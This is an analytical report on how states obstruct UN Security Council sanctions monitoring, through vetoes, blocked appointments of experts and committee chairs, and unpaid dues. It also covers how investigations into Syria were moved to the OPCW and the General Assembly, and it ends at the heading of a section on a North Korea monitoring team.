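Russia and China could have let the resolution pass and kept blocking the appointments, but they probably had a legal reason to veto it. A renewal would have been a new Council decision that treated the sanctions as in force, which would have undermined their claim that the Council had finished with the matter. Nebenzia told the Council that the draft had no legal basis. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that pressing ahead with an "obviously controversial" text would damage the Council's unity and hinder diplomacy,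 according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026).

The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, gave a different explanation, saying the experts "would have shined the light" on prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. The evidence for this motive is weaker than in the North Korean case, where the panel had begun to write about Russia's arms purchases shortly before the veto. The panel on Iran had written nothing, and Russia had rejected snapback before the panel existed. Still, the two explanations are compatible, because Russia's legal position leaves it free to trade arms with Iran, and that gives it a reason to keep investigators away.

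The United States could have withdrawn the draft, but the mandate would still have expired nine days later. Russia and China had urged it not to hold the vote, and Locetta said the vetoes were no surprise. By holding the vote, the United States made Russia and China end the panel in public, and the General Assembly then had to debate the veto.

### What could return without cooperation

| Part of the arrangement | What it needed | Position after the veto |
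|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | No new decision to return, but governments have to apply them | Back in force, according to the Secretariat and most Council members; Russia and China disagree |
| Committee | No new decision to return, but consensus to act | Has handled exemption requests |
| Committee chair | Consensus | Nobody appointed |
| Reports every 90 days | Consensus | Blocked in March and June 2026 |
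| Panel's mandate | A new resolution by 26 September 2026 | Vetoed |
| Panel's members | Consensus | Nobody appointed |

Paragraph 12 of resolution 2231 restored the old resolutions "in the same manner as they applied before". That brought back the prohibitions, but also the consensus rules and a panel whose mandate expired after a year. The prohibitions could return at a set hour because nobody had to act, but the panel couldn't start work until someone had chosen its experts, and it needed a body willing to receive its reports. An opponent could obstruct either step.

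The drafters could have protected the monitoring as well. Resolution 2231 could have let the Secretary-General appoint the experts after a snapback without the committee's approval. The panel could have reported directly to the Council and kept its mandate for as long as the sanctions lasted. Russia and China could still have ignored the experts' letters, and both might have refused such terms in 2015. But they did accept that year that they could not veto the return of the sanctions, which was arguably a bigger concession. By September 2025, some analysts were warning that the two might obstruct the committee and the panel even if the sanctions were legally binding. By then, any resolution to fix this would have needed both countries' agreement.

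The Council could still get information about the nuclear programme from the IAEA, which has its own inspection agreement with Iran and continued to report. The agency has put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, but has lacked the access needed to verify it since the bombing of June 2025. The panel would have investigated breaches of the sanctions, including the arms embargo and the asset freeze, and the Council now has no independent experts of its own doing that work.

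At the General Assembly's debate two weeks after the veto, the British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). She acknowledged that the committee's work would be harder without the panel. France said it would study how to ensure that states apply the sanctions, and the Associated Press suggested that Western governments might set up a monitoring team outside the UN. The United States said it would stop trying to establish the panel through the committee and would concentrate on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated, both of which also require Russia and China to agree.

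## Disabling a monitoring body without a veto, through money, staff and appointments

The panel on Iran had a mandate for a year but never started work. A mandate permits a monitoring body to operate, but the body also needs experts, money, a committee that can receive its reports, and visas for any visits to the places it covers. A state that withholds one of these can stop much of the monitoring while the mandate stays in force.

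More states can use this method than can use a veto. Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so any of the 15 Council members can hold up a decision, including an elected member whose lone vote could not defeat a resolution. States outside the Council can refuse visas or stop paying their dues.

### Experts who never start

The Iran panel stayed empty because Council members had to agree on its experts by consensus. Under such a rule, one member can keep a post empty by objecting, and doesn't have to defend the objection in a public meeting.

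Obstruction may not explain the whole delay, because the Secretariat was still selecting candidates more than five months into the panel's twelve-month mandate. Slow recruitment reduces the working time of any body with a one-year mandate, because the expiry date doesn't move. A panel that takes four months to hire its experts has eight months left, and it needs some of that time to write its final report.

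A state can have good reasons to object to an expert, such as a conflict of interest or a lack of relevant skills. But a rule that requires the whole committee's consent, like the one Russia proposed for the North Korea panel in 2023, lets any member block every candidate indefinitely. The Council could allow objections and still fill the posts, for example by requiring written reasons within a few weeks and letting the Secretary-General decide if members still disagree.

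A government under investigation can also keep the experts out, as Mali did by revoking their visas, although this did not stop the panel from reporting.

### How the Council chooses its chairs

A committee's chair runs its meetings, briefs the Council on its work and manages requests to add names to a sanctions list or remove them. By custom, the chairs are elected members. The permanent members used to share out the posts with little consultation, and by 2015 the elected members were frustrated enough to demand a say, according to Security Council Report's *Impact of a Delay in Subsidiary Body Chairs Appointments* (2025). Since 2016 the five incoming members have generally drawn up a list of proposed chairs, which then goes to the permanent members for approval.

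Council members treat the list of chairs as a package, so they don't confirm any chair until they have agreed on all of them. They publish the result in a note by the Council's president, which needs the consent of all 15 members. A disagreement over one committee can therefore leave about two dozen bodies without chairs, including working groups unrelated to sanctions.

The target date for a provisional agreement is 1 October, three months before the new chairs start. The Council has never met it, but until recently the delays were short. They ran three working days into 2021, seven into 2022 and 17 into 2023, according to *Five months after target date, Council finally names 2025 bureaux* (Sievers and Daws, 2025). In the 2023 talks, at least one permanent member objected to a footnote saying that Japan would chair a working group the following year. Members agreed on the list once they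 removed the footnote.

### Five months without chairs in 2025

Denmark, Greece, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia joined the Council in January 2025. Several of them wanted to chair the same bodies, and it took them months to agree on a list. One or more permanent members then objected to several successive versions, and each change affected other parts of the package. At a meeting on 17 April, one permanent member still opposed some of the proposed posts. The Council named the chairs on 29 May, after a compromise under which Denmark and Pakistan would share the chair of one working group and Greece and Pakistan that of another.

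Competition for posts explains much of this delay. Neither Security Council Report nor Sievers and Daws suggest that a state was trying to disable a particular committee, although permanent members often don't explain why they object to a candidate. The delay still disrupted monitoring. When Security Council Report described it that spring, expert reports, including those on the Central African Republic and Haiti, were still unpublished because a member was uncomfortable with the Council's president acting as committee chair. Many governments rely on such reports, which can go out of date before they are published.

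Sievers and Daws called the delay an anomaly that was unlikely to recur. The next one began seven months later and lasted longer.

### The Iran committee and the deadlock of 2026

The elected members moved faster for 2026 and had a list ready by October 2025, but the permanent members replied only in late December, according to Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026). The United States apparently opposed letting Colombia chair the Haiti committee because of tensions between Donald Trump and Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro. Colombia gave up the post in December, and several members expected a deal by January.

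The harder dispute was about the Iran committee. Russia and China deny that snapback revived the committee and would not accept a package that included it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States insisted on including it. Neither side would give way, because each thought that doing so would concede its legal case.

Colombia, which had taken on finding a compromise, held informal meetings from late March and proposed separating the Iran committee from the rest. The 15 members would first agree orally on who would chair it. The committee would then meet and appoint that person itself, relying on a 1998 Council note under which committees appoint their own officers. Finally, the president would publish a list of all the other chairs, with no mention of the Iran committee.

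Most members apparently agreed to the plan. This was a concession by the three Western permanent members, which had strongly opposed treating the Iran committee separately. The plan would also have met Russia and China's objection to including the committee in the published list. But it still required the committee to meet, and Russia and China apparently would not accept a meeting of a body they do not recognise.

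Closed consultations on 21 May produced no progress. Some members hoped that a political settlement over Iran would solve the problem, but the memorandum that Iran and the United States signed on 17 June put off nuclear questions until a final deal. On 30 July the ten elected members wrote to the Council's president to complain. On 19 August they and the five states due to join in 2027 made a public statement, which Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Press Stakeout on Subsidiary Bodies* (2026). They called the delay the longest in the Council's history and said that practical solutions existed but the willingness to compromise was missing.

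On that date, the Council had still not agreed on any of the chairs. The Iran committee had none on 10 September, The National reported. It is less clear whether the other committees have chairs now. The Libya committee added a ship to its sanctions list on 24 November, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council Committee concerning Libya Adds Vessel to Its Sanctions List* (2026), but that doesn't show it had a chair, because the Council's monthly presidents had been handling such requests for committees without chairs.

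### What the monthly presidents could do

The presidents were using a rule that members had written for a much shorter gap. Sievers and Daws (2023), in *2023 presidential note establishes contingency measure*, date the rule to 21 August 2023. If members have not agreed on the chairs by 1 January, the Council's president for January takes over all the chairs' duties. A small precedent dates from December 1999, when the president handled official business for the new committee on the Taliban and al-Qaeda until it got a chair, as *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* notes.

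The rule covers only January. In 2025 members informally agreed that later presidents would continue the arrangement, but some objected to particular uses of the power. A president could hold informal consultations but could not convene a committee meeting. The presidency also rotates monthly, which leaves each president little time to learn the details of two dozen files.

| Work | What happened without chairs |
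|---|---|
| Requests for exemptions and new listings | Presidents generally processed them |
| Discussion of expert reports | Presidents held seven consultations between March and June 2026 |
| Publication of expert reports | Some came out in early 2025, but others waited |
| Briefings to committees by UN agencies, and by experts between reports | Stopped |
| Briefings for the wider UN membership on expert reports | Many did not take place |
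| Working group on children and armed conflict | Finished its conclusions on one country in 2025 and left seven reports waiting |

The backlog on children and armed conflict covers Burkina Faso, Mali, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen. The working group's conclusions put pressure on governments and armed groups to stop abusing children. The group generally aims to adopt 14 sets of conclusions in two years, but in 2025 it had only about half a year to negotiate them.

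Presidents did only the urgent work, partly because they were busy with their other duties. Some members also apparently thought that if the committees worked normally, there would be less pressure to agree on the chairs. That would have given states that wanted working committees a reason to let some of the work stop.

National positions also affected what a president would do. China, as president in May 2026, chose not to circulate the report on the Iran committee, so Colombia had to circulate it after taking over in June. Elected members can obstruct as well. In March 2025 Denmark, then president, planned to give a briefing on the Sudan committee's work that the Council itself had required, but dropped it after another elected member expressed reservations.

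Missing reports and briefings also deprive members of current evidence, which could affect whether a mandate survives a close vote. Security Council Report's *Briefing by the Outgoing Chairs of the Security Council's Subsidiary Bodies* (2025) records that on 30 May 2025, the day after members settled the chairs, the Council renewed its sanctions on South Sudan with six abstentions. The resolution must have passed with exactly the nine votes it needed, so one more abstention would have ended the sanctions without a veto. Nothing suggests that the missing chairs influenced that vote.

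### Rules that would keep the posts filled

Most of the proposed remedies try to give each body a chair even when members disagree. Sievers and Daws suggest that an elected member that chaired a body the previous year and is still on the Council should keep chairing it until the new list is ready. In 2025 this would have kept 13 of the 24 bodies fully working. Security Council Report has suggested that each body have a vice-chair from a state that will remain on the Council, who could take over. At an open debate in August 2026, South Korea proposed a smaller change, which was for the Council presidents of the previous and following months to help the current one (United Nations, 2026).

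Automatic rotation would go further. The Military Staff Committee, which advises the Council on military matters and consists only of the permanent members, changes its chair every month in a fixed order. The 2025 delay did not affect it because its chair did not need anyone's agreement to take over. But with automatic rotation, a small delegation might have to chair a demanding committee on a subject it knows little about.

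These changes might not have given the Iran committee a chair in 2026. It had only just come back, so it had no chair from the year before, and Russia and China would probably have rejected a rotation that included it. But the changes could have stopped the dispute from spreading to committees whose existence nobody contested.

The Council normally makes such changes through another presidential note, which again needs all 15 members to agree. Members could instead try to appoint chairs by resolution. If the Council treated that resolution as procedural, no permanent member could veto it. Security Council Report says it's unclear whether the Council would treat it that way, and members are wary of making resolutions the normal method.

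### Budgets and unpaid dues

No state can veto funding, because the General Assembly, rather than the Security Council, approves the UN's budget under Article 17 of the Charter. The Assembly's Fifth Committee, in which every member state has a seat, examines the budget first. The Assembly then decides by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. A government that wants to cut an investigation's funds therefore has to win votes or offer to support the wider budget in exchange for the cut. It can seek such a deal because the Fifth Committee usually tries to reach consensus.

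A large contributor can do more damage by not paying. The United States is assessed for 22 per cent of the regular budget, more than any other state. If its payment arrives late or not at all, the Secretariat may lack the cash to fill an investigator's post that the Assembly has approved. Under Article 19, a state loses its vote in the Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years, unless the Assembly excuses it. The article does not affect Security Council votes, so a permanent member can withhold its dues and still vote on the mandates they would fund.

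Withholding dues is an imprecise way to target one body, because regular contributions go into a common fund. A shortfall affects programmes the state likes as well as those it dislikes, and the Secretariat decides much of what to postpone. A hiring freeze would probably hurt a new investigation more than an established one, which already has staff. It could also hurt a panel whose experts are on one-year contracts more than an office with permanent employees. Both effects could occur even if nobody intended them.

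Budget limits have already reduced the Council's capacity to supervise its own work. In 2025 they restricted how many meetings the Council and its subsidiary bodies could hold each week, which made it harder to clear the backlog once the chairs were in place. South Korea, which led the working group on peacekeeping that year, struggled to fit the group's meetings into the Council's crowded programme. Members have also visited field operations less often. The Council made three to five formal visits a year in the period leading up to 2020 but only four in total over the next six years. Shamala Kandiah Thompson, who heads Security Council Report, told the August debate that money and political division were two of the reasons.

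### A quieter method than the veto

| Method | Who can use it | What the public sees | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of a renewal | One permanent member | A recorded vote and a General Assembly debate | The Council adopts a new resolution |
| Blocking experts or chairs | Any Council member | Often no official record | The objector gives way |
| Refusing visas | The government concerned | Perhaps a paragraph in the panel's report | The government changes its mind |
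| Cutting the budget | Enough states in the General Assembly | The approved budget, and a vote if there is one | The Assembly restores the money |
| Not paying dues | Any UN member, though small ones have little effect | Late or missing payments | The state pays |

A veto is hard to hide because it takes a public vote and leads to a debate in the General Assembly. The Assembly made those debates automatic in April 2022. Between then and August 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Working Methods* (2026), permanent members cast 25 vetoes on 18 draft resolutions and three amendments, and the Assembly discussed every one.

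A blocked appointment does not trigger a debate. In August 2026 the elected members publicized the matter themselves by speaking to the press, but their statement did not name the states responsible, referring only to members that "continue to withhold agreement". A government that wants to stop monitoring with little damage to its reputation may therefore prefer blocking appointments to using a veto, if it has the choice.

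Obstructing a panel through money, staff or appointments is legally easier to reverse than blocking its renewal. If Russia and China had accepted the proposed experts in June 2026, the Iran panel could have started under its existing mandate, whereas after September it would have needed a new resolution. In practice, much of the loss is permanent, because the panel cannot recover the months it spent without experts, and the staff of departing chairs often leave New York before their successors can learn from them. An objector can also give way just before a mandate expires, and so appear cooperative while leaving little time for an investigation.

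### Telling obstruction from shortage

A post may be empty because the Secretariat has no money, because it is recruiting slowly, or because a state is objecting to every candidate, and the vacancy alone doesn't show which. These problems need different remedies, since extra money will not help a panel whose members the Council refuses to approve.

It would help most if the Secretariat published, for each post, the dates when the money became available, when it proposed a candidate and when members replied. If candidates reached the committee promptly and then waited for months, money did not cause the delay. Written reasons for objections would also help to distinguish concern about one expert from opposition to the whole panel.

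Comparing panels would test whether a general shortage explains the delays. A shortage should delay panels that embarrass no major power about as much as those that do, after allowing for their size and age. If only the panels investigating one state's conduct were short of staff, and that state had objected to their candidates, deliberate obstruction would be much more likely. The comparison works less well for chairs, because the package rule spreads a dispute over one committee to all the others. In 2026, for example, the committee on the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no chair for reasons unrelated to that country.

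The motives in that dispute remain contested. In *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026), Daniel Forti of Crisis Group said that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of sanctions on Iran and had shown no interest in compromise. In the August debate, Russia blamed Western states, saying they had tied the other chairs to an unfounded demand of their own.

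Russia and China's legal position is enough to explain why they refused a chair for the Iran committee, but not why they would want the other committees to go without one. Forti's accusation of retaliation therefore needs further evidence. Their rejection of Colombia's plan is some evidence, but that plan would have required them to accept a meeting of the Iran committee. A fairer test would be an offer to appoint every undisputed chair immediately and leave the Iran committee for later, with no side giving up its legal claim. Retaliation would be the natural explanation if Russia refused that offer, but if the Western members refused it, they would share responsibility for the other vacancies.

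## Moving investigations to bodies that decide by majority

Governments that cannot start or continue an investigation through the Security Council can try to set one up in a body that decides by majority, where no single state can block a decision. They did this twice over Syria's civil war. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly created a body to gather evidence of crimes there, after the Council had repeatedly failed to refer the case to the International Criminal Court. In June 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, took over an inquiry that Russia had ended by veto seven months earlier.

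### The inquiry into chemical attacks

By early 2015 an OPCW fact-finding mission had found repeated use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria, but its mandate did not let it determine who was responsible. On 7 August the Council unanimously approved a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, with a one-year mandate to do so. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* required it to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind attacks that the mission had confirmed or thought likely. Syria had to give the investigators full access to any place, person or material they had reasonable grounds to want.

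Three people led the inquiry, with a staff of 23 in New York, The Hague and Damascus, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Fact Sheet* (2018). The mandate's expiry date disrupted the inquiry long before the final veto. The Council was late in extending the mandate in 2016, and many experienced investigators left. Uruguay's ambassador later said that six months had passed before the inquiry could operate again.

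In 2016 the investigators held Syria's armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for one in August 2015. In their last report, on 26 October 2017, they blamed Islamic State for using sulfur mustard at Umm Hawsh in September 2016, and the Syrian government for releasing sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017.

The Council voted on four drafts to extend the inquiry that autumn.

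| Date in 2017 | Draft | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One year | 11 | Russia (veto), Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | One year, from the United States | 11 | Russia (veto), Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 16 November | One year with changes, written by Russia and put forward by Bolivia | 4 | 7 members | 4 members |
| 17 November | One month, from Japan | 12 | Russia (veto), Bolivia | China |

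The October vote took place two days before the last report was due. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism* records that Russia's ambassador, Nebenzia, wanted to wait until 7 November so that members could read the report first, but lost a procedural vote on adjourning. Waiting meant that Russia would decide whether the inquiry survived once it knew what the investigators had concluded about its ally, although it is reasonable to judge a body's work before extending it. The British ambassador objected to linking the mandate to the report at all.

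In November Russia objected to the inquiry's methods, and it had some support. Egypt voted for Japan's draft but agreed with Russia that the investigators should visit the sites of attacks and collect samples promptly. Japan's draft asked the Secretary-General to propose ways to restructure the inquiry, in wording that the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, called virtually identical to Russia's own. According to the UN Security Council's *8107th meeting* (2017), Nebenzia answered that nobody could write proposals reflecting views so far apart, and that Russia would accept no extension until the Council had fixed the inquiry's basic faults.

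That refusal makes it harder to believe that Russia mainly wanted reform, because it could have accepted a one-month extension and still vetoed the next one in December. The rival draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, yet Nebenzia said that the three Western permanent members had "effectively vetoed" it and so had closed the inquiry themselves.

The inquiry ended at midnight on 17 November. Sweden's ambassador had said in October that 60 alleged cases were still outstanding.

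### A two-thirds vote in The Hague

For the next seven months, no international body had the job of naming those who used chemical weapons in Syria. Russian vetoes stopped several attempts in the Council to start a new inquiry, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, and the OPCW's director-general called the result a "major gap". An attack on the town of Douma killed dozens of people in April 2018, during that gap. The prospect of being named had not deterred whoever used sarin at Khan Shaykhun while the earlier inquiry had a mandate, so the timing of the Douma attack does not necessarily mean that the veto encouraged it.

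On 30 May 2018 eleven governments, including Britain, France and the United States, asked for a special session of the OPCW's conference, in which every party to the treaty has a seat. Britain had its own reason, because someone had used a nerve agent that March against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent living in England. The conference tries to settle matters of substance by consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Abstentions don't count as votes.

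Opponents of the British draft proposed five amendments, none of which got more than 23 votes. On 27 June the conference adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24, and these totals match the list of each state's vote in the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). The draft needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71 of 106, so it passed with 11 to spare. Russia and China voted against it, but each had only one vote, like every other state. If the 82 states in favour had not changed their votes, defeating the draft would have taken 18 more votes against.

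Of the 152 states that took part in the session, 82 (54 per cent) voted in favour and 46 voted neither way. The 82 votes would have fallen well short of the required majority if abstentions had counted.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) required the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators in cases where the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, and on which the Security Council's earlier inquiry had not already reported. It set no end date, so a state that wants to stop the work needs a two-thirds majority to cancel it or cut its funds, whereas Russia had needed only its own vote to stop the Council's inquiry.

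Russia and Syria have called the arrangement illegal. Russia argues that blaming a state for an attack is a matter for the Security Council, and that the OPCW's members could not give the organisation that power without amending the treaty. Supporters cite the articles that let the conference decide any question within the treaty's scope and oversee compliance. Their reading seems better, because it is hard to oversee a ban on using a weapon without asking who used it. But no court has ruled on the point, and a large majority vote does not prove that the arrangement is legal.

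### Five reports on old attacks

The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019 and has published five reports.

| Attack | Weapon | Found responsible | Year of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin, chlorine, sarin | Syrian air force | 2020 |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 2021 |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 2023 |
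| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State | 2024 |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | 2026 |

In passages of the first report quoted by Al-Bab (2020), the team traced the sarin bomb of 30 March to a Su-22 aircraft of the 50th Brigade that had taken off from Shayrat airbase. It also found that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of Ltamenah's hospital, affecting at least 30 people.

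The team reports what it has "reasonable grounds" to believe. Roughly, this means the evidence is good enough for a careful person to reach the same conclusion, though other explanations may remain possible. International fact-finding bodies consistently use this standard, the OPCW said, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. A criminal court requires stronger evidence, so a prosecutor could use a report as a starting point but could not convict a pilot on it.

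Syria and Russia said that the Douma attack was staged. The team tested several theories that Russia had backed and could not substantiate them. The Marea report also counts against the charge that the team existed only to accuse Syria. According to Arab News, it concluded that the mustard shells had come from territory under Islamic State's control.

Identifying culprits took much longer after the move to the OPCW. The Council's inquiry had named a culprit for Khan Shaykhun within seven months. The OPCW's new team published its findings on Ltamenah and Saraqib about three years after the attacks, on Douma after nearly five, and on Kafr Zeita after more than nine. The team started late, and the Syrian government would not cooperate with it. A member of the team first entered Syria in February 2025, two months after rebels overthrew Assad, according to the OPCW (2026). Table.Media's *OPCW*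 (2026) reported that the Kafr Zeita investigation was the first in which Syria cooperated.

### Evidence for courts that do not yet have a case

On 21 December 2016, while the Council's chemical weapons inquiry was still running, the General Assembly created the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism for Syria (IIIM) by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. No international court had jurisdiction over most of the crimes in Syria, because the country had not joined the International Criminal Court and the Council had not referred the case to it. The IIIM was meant to collect evidence before it disappeared and keep it for any court that could later use it.

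The UN General Assembly's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2016) directs the mechanism to collect, preserve and analyse evidence of serious crimes by any side, and to prepare files for national, regional or international courts. The mechanism cannot charge or arrest anyone. The Assembly "calls upon" states to cooperate, which is a request, whereas the Security Council had told Syria that it was obliged to admit the chemical weapons investigators.

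Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN argued in its *Note verbale dated 8 February 2017* that analysing evidence and preparing files were a prosecutor's work, and that the General Assembly could not give a new body prosecutorial powers it did not have itself. In Russia's view, creating such a body required either a Council decision or Syria's consent. Opponents also cited Article 12 of the Charter, which bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it.

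Just Security's *Russia Maintains Objection to General Assembly's Mechanism for Syria* answers the objection by pointing out that the IIIM has no compulsory powers. It depends on what states, organisations and witnesses choose to give it, and cannot enter Syria without permission. Collecting evidence that meets the standards of a criminal court doesn't make it a prosecutor. Article 10 of the Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope, and Article 22 lets it create the subsidiary bodies it needs for its work, so it may set up a body to collect facts for those discussions.

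This answer is convincing about the powers, but it justifies the IIIM as an aid to the Assembly's discussions, even though the IIIM's files are for courts. On Article 12, the Assembly's supporters can cite the International Court of Justice, which accepted in 2004 that the Assembly and the Council may deal with the same matter in parallel. Russia was right that the Assembly had never created such a body before, but the lack of precedent doesn't necessarily mean the Assembly abused its power.

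Russia also warned about the IIIM's funding, which at first came from voluntary contributions. Its ambassador at the time, Vitaly Churkin, suggested that donors would expect something in return, according to Interfax's *UN General Assembly is not authorized to create structures* (2016). This was a fair concern about any investigation that depends on interested governments for money. The Secretary-General has included the IIIM in the UN's regular budget since 2020, which makes it less dependent on donors but exposes it to budget cuts. At the end of January 2026, donors still funded 16 of its 70 filled posts, and it had turned down some requests for analysis and interviews because it lacked funds.

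Russia's note also maintained that no court could use the evidence. Prosecutors and courts have evidently disagreed, since they had sent the IIIM 544 requests for assistance from 17 jurisdictions by 31 January 2026, according to its *Report of the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2026). The OPCW has also given the IIIM material from its Douma investigation, as the 2018 decision required. The OPCW gathered that evidence to identify the air force responsible, but it may one day help to convict individuals.

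### Myanmar and the missing in Syria

In 2018 the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states that decides by simple majority, created a mechanism similar to the IIIM to collect evidence of crimes in Myanmar. China voted against it but has no veto there. United Nations University's *International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism* (2024) traces the Myanmar body's design to the Syrian one.

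In June 2023 the General Assembly set up another institution to find out what had happened to people who disappeared in Syria and to give their families answers, whether or not anyone goes on trial. The IIIM shares information with it where the original sources consent.

Both bodies did work that the Security Council had never taken on, rather than replacing a mandate that a veto had ended. This is easier in one respect, because the new body doesn't have to recover files and staff from an old one. By contrast, the OPCW's team began work 19 months after the Joint Investigative Mechanism closed.

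### A debate after every veto

On 26 April 2022, the General Assembly adopted resolution 76/262, which requires it to hold a debate after each veto unless it is already meeting in an emergency special session on the same situation. The United Nations reported that Russia objected, saying that permanent members already explain their vetoes in the Council and that the real problem was some members' unwillingness to compromise.

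Under the rule, governments without a seat on the Council also hear a permanent member explain its veto. After ending the panel on North Korea, Russia had to defend its veto before them, and it used the debate to offer to extend the panel for another year.

There is no sign that the rule has made vetoes rarer. The United States vetoed two drafts on the war in Gaza in 2025, and Russia vetoed two amendments to a draft on Ukraine, according to Security Council Report. There might have been more vetoes without the rule, but nobody can observe that. The Assembly held debates after the vetoes on aid to Syria, the Mali sanctions and the panels on North Korea and Iran, and none of those debates restored the mandate. The resolution requires the Assembly only to meet, so to continue an investigation, some government still has to write a proposal, find the votes and secure a budget.

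In March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a further proposal that the Assembly define "party to a dispute", so that the Council would start applying the Charter's rule that such parties abstain from voting. That might have helped in Georgia in 2009, but it would not help sanctions panels, which the rule doesn't cover.

### The Laos subcommittee of 1959

The Council could also create an inquiry itself by treating the decision as procedural, which would remove the veto. It did this in September 1959, after Laos accused North Vietnam of helping rebels in Laos. France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a subcommittee of four Council members (Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia) to examine the statements made to the Council, conduct any inquiries it thought necessary and report back.

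The Soviet Union said it could veto the draft as a matter of substance, and could also veto a decision on the preliminary question of whether the draft was procedural. The Council's Italian president ruled that creating a subsidiary organ was procedural because the relevant article appears in the Charter under the heading "Procedure". Ten of the Council's then 11 members voted for the subcommittee. The Soviet Union voted against it and called the resolution illegal, but the subcommittee's four members went to Laos anyway. They reported in November that the rebels had received support from North Vietnam, but that the evidence did not clearly establish whether North Vietnamese regular troops had crossed the border.

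In principle, a majority could do the same today. Under the Council's rules, a president's ruling stands unless the members vote to overturn it. That now takes nine of the fifteen votes, so seven members could protect a ruling by not voting to overturn it. The General Assembly recommended treating subsidiary organs this way ten years before Laos.

The main obstacle is a statement that the great powers made at San Francisco in June 1945, during the Charter negotiations. They argued that the veto should apply even to a decision to investigate, because it could begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They also wanted the veto to apply to the preliminary question of whether a matter is procedural, and so exempt from the veto. In 1948 the Soviet Union used this "double veto" to stop a subcommittee that would have heard evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. The statement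 is not part of the Charter, and the majority overrode it in 1959, but the permanent members have had little reason to abandon it.

The three Western members that benefited in 1959 would also give up their own veto over inquiries. If nine votes were enough to create an inquiry, a majority could open one into the conduct of the United States or of Israel, which the United States has often shielded with its veto. The Laos resolution was also modest. Its sponsors presented the subcommittee as a way to help the Council examine statements, and the government of Laos wanted the visit. An inquiry with a right to enter an unwilling state would be much harder to present as procedural.

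### What a majority cannot order

| Power | Security Council | OPCW conference | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote needed | Nine of 15 and no veto | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds of those voting on important questions |
| Gather and publish evidence | Yes | Yes, on chemical weapons | Yes |
| Make a state admit investigators | Yes | Only as far as the treaty already does | No |
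| Impose sanctions that bind all UN members | Yes | No, but it may recommend measures | No, but it may recommend them |

The OPCW can go further than the Assembly because its members accepted duties when they joined the treaty. The clearest example is the challenge inspection, in which one party demands an inspection of a site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so no single state can block it. But no party used the procedure in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared the political damage if an inspection they demanded found nothing.

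The conference can also penalise a member within the organisation. In April 2021, after the team's first report, it suspended Syria's right to vote there. It could not require every country to freeze the assets of the officers responsible, which would have taken a Security Council resolution.

Some binding duties outlasted the Council's inquiry because they had no expiry date. Resolution 2118 of 2013 obliged Syria to cooperate fully with the OPCW, and it remained in force after November 2017. Syria still refused to work with the new team, and any penalty would have needed a resolution that Russia could veto. An open-ended duty remains legally binding but may have little practical effect while a permanent member protects the state that ignores it.

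The IIIM gained access to Syria after a change of government. In the spring of 2026, more than nine years after it was created, it announced that Syria had authorised it for the first time to investigate on Syrian territory, including at a detention facility linked to serious violations (IIIM's *General Assembly Briefing on Syria* (2026)). The new authorities could still refuse it access. For months they had not answered its requests to open an office in Damascus and post a liaison officer there, though by April they had given it permission to send an evidence officer.

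Whether a field mission could move to the General Assembly also depends on the host state's consent. In 1956, after Britain and France vetoed Council action over their attack on Egypt, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force that entered Egypt with its government's agreement. Macedonia wanted its UN force to stay in 1999, so the Assembly could arguably have tried something similar there if enough states had been willing to pay for it and supply troops.

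A panel of experts should be among the easiest bodies to move to the General Assembly, because it never had the power to compel anyone. An Assembly body could have done most of what the panel on North Korea did, although it would have lacked the direct link to a sanctions committee, and some governments might have ignored its letters. In 2024, several delegations wanted the Assembly to continue the panel's work, but 11 governments set up their own monitoring team instead.

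## Monitoring by a group of willing states, the North Korea sanctions team

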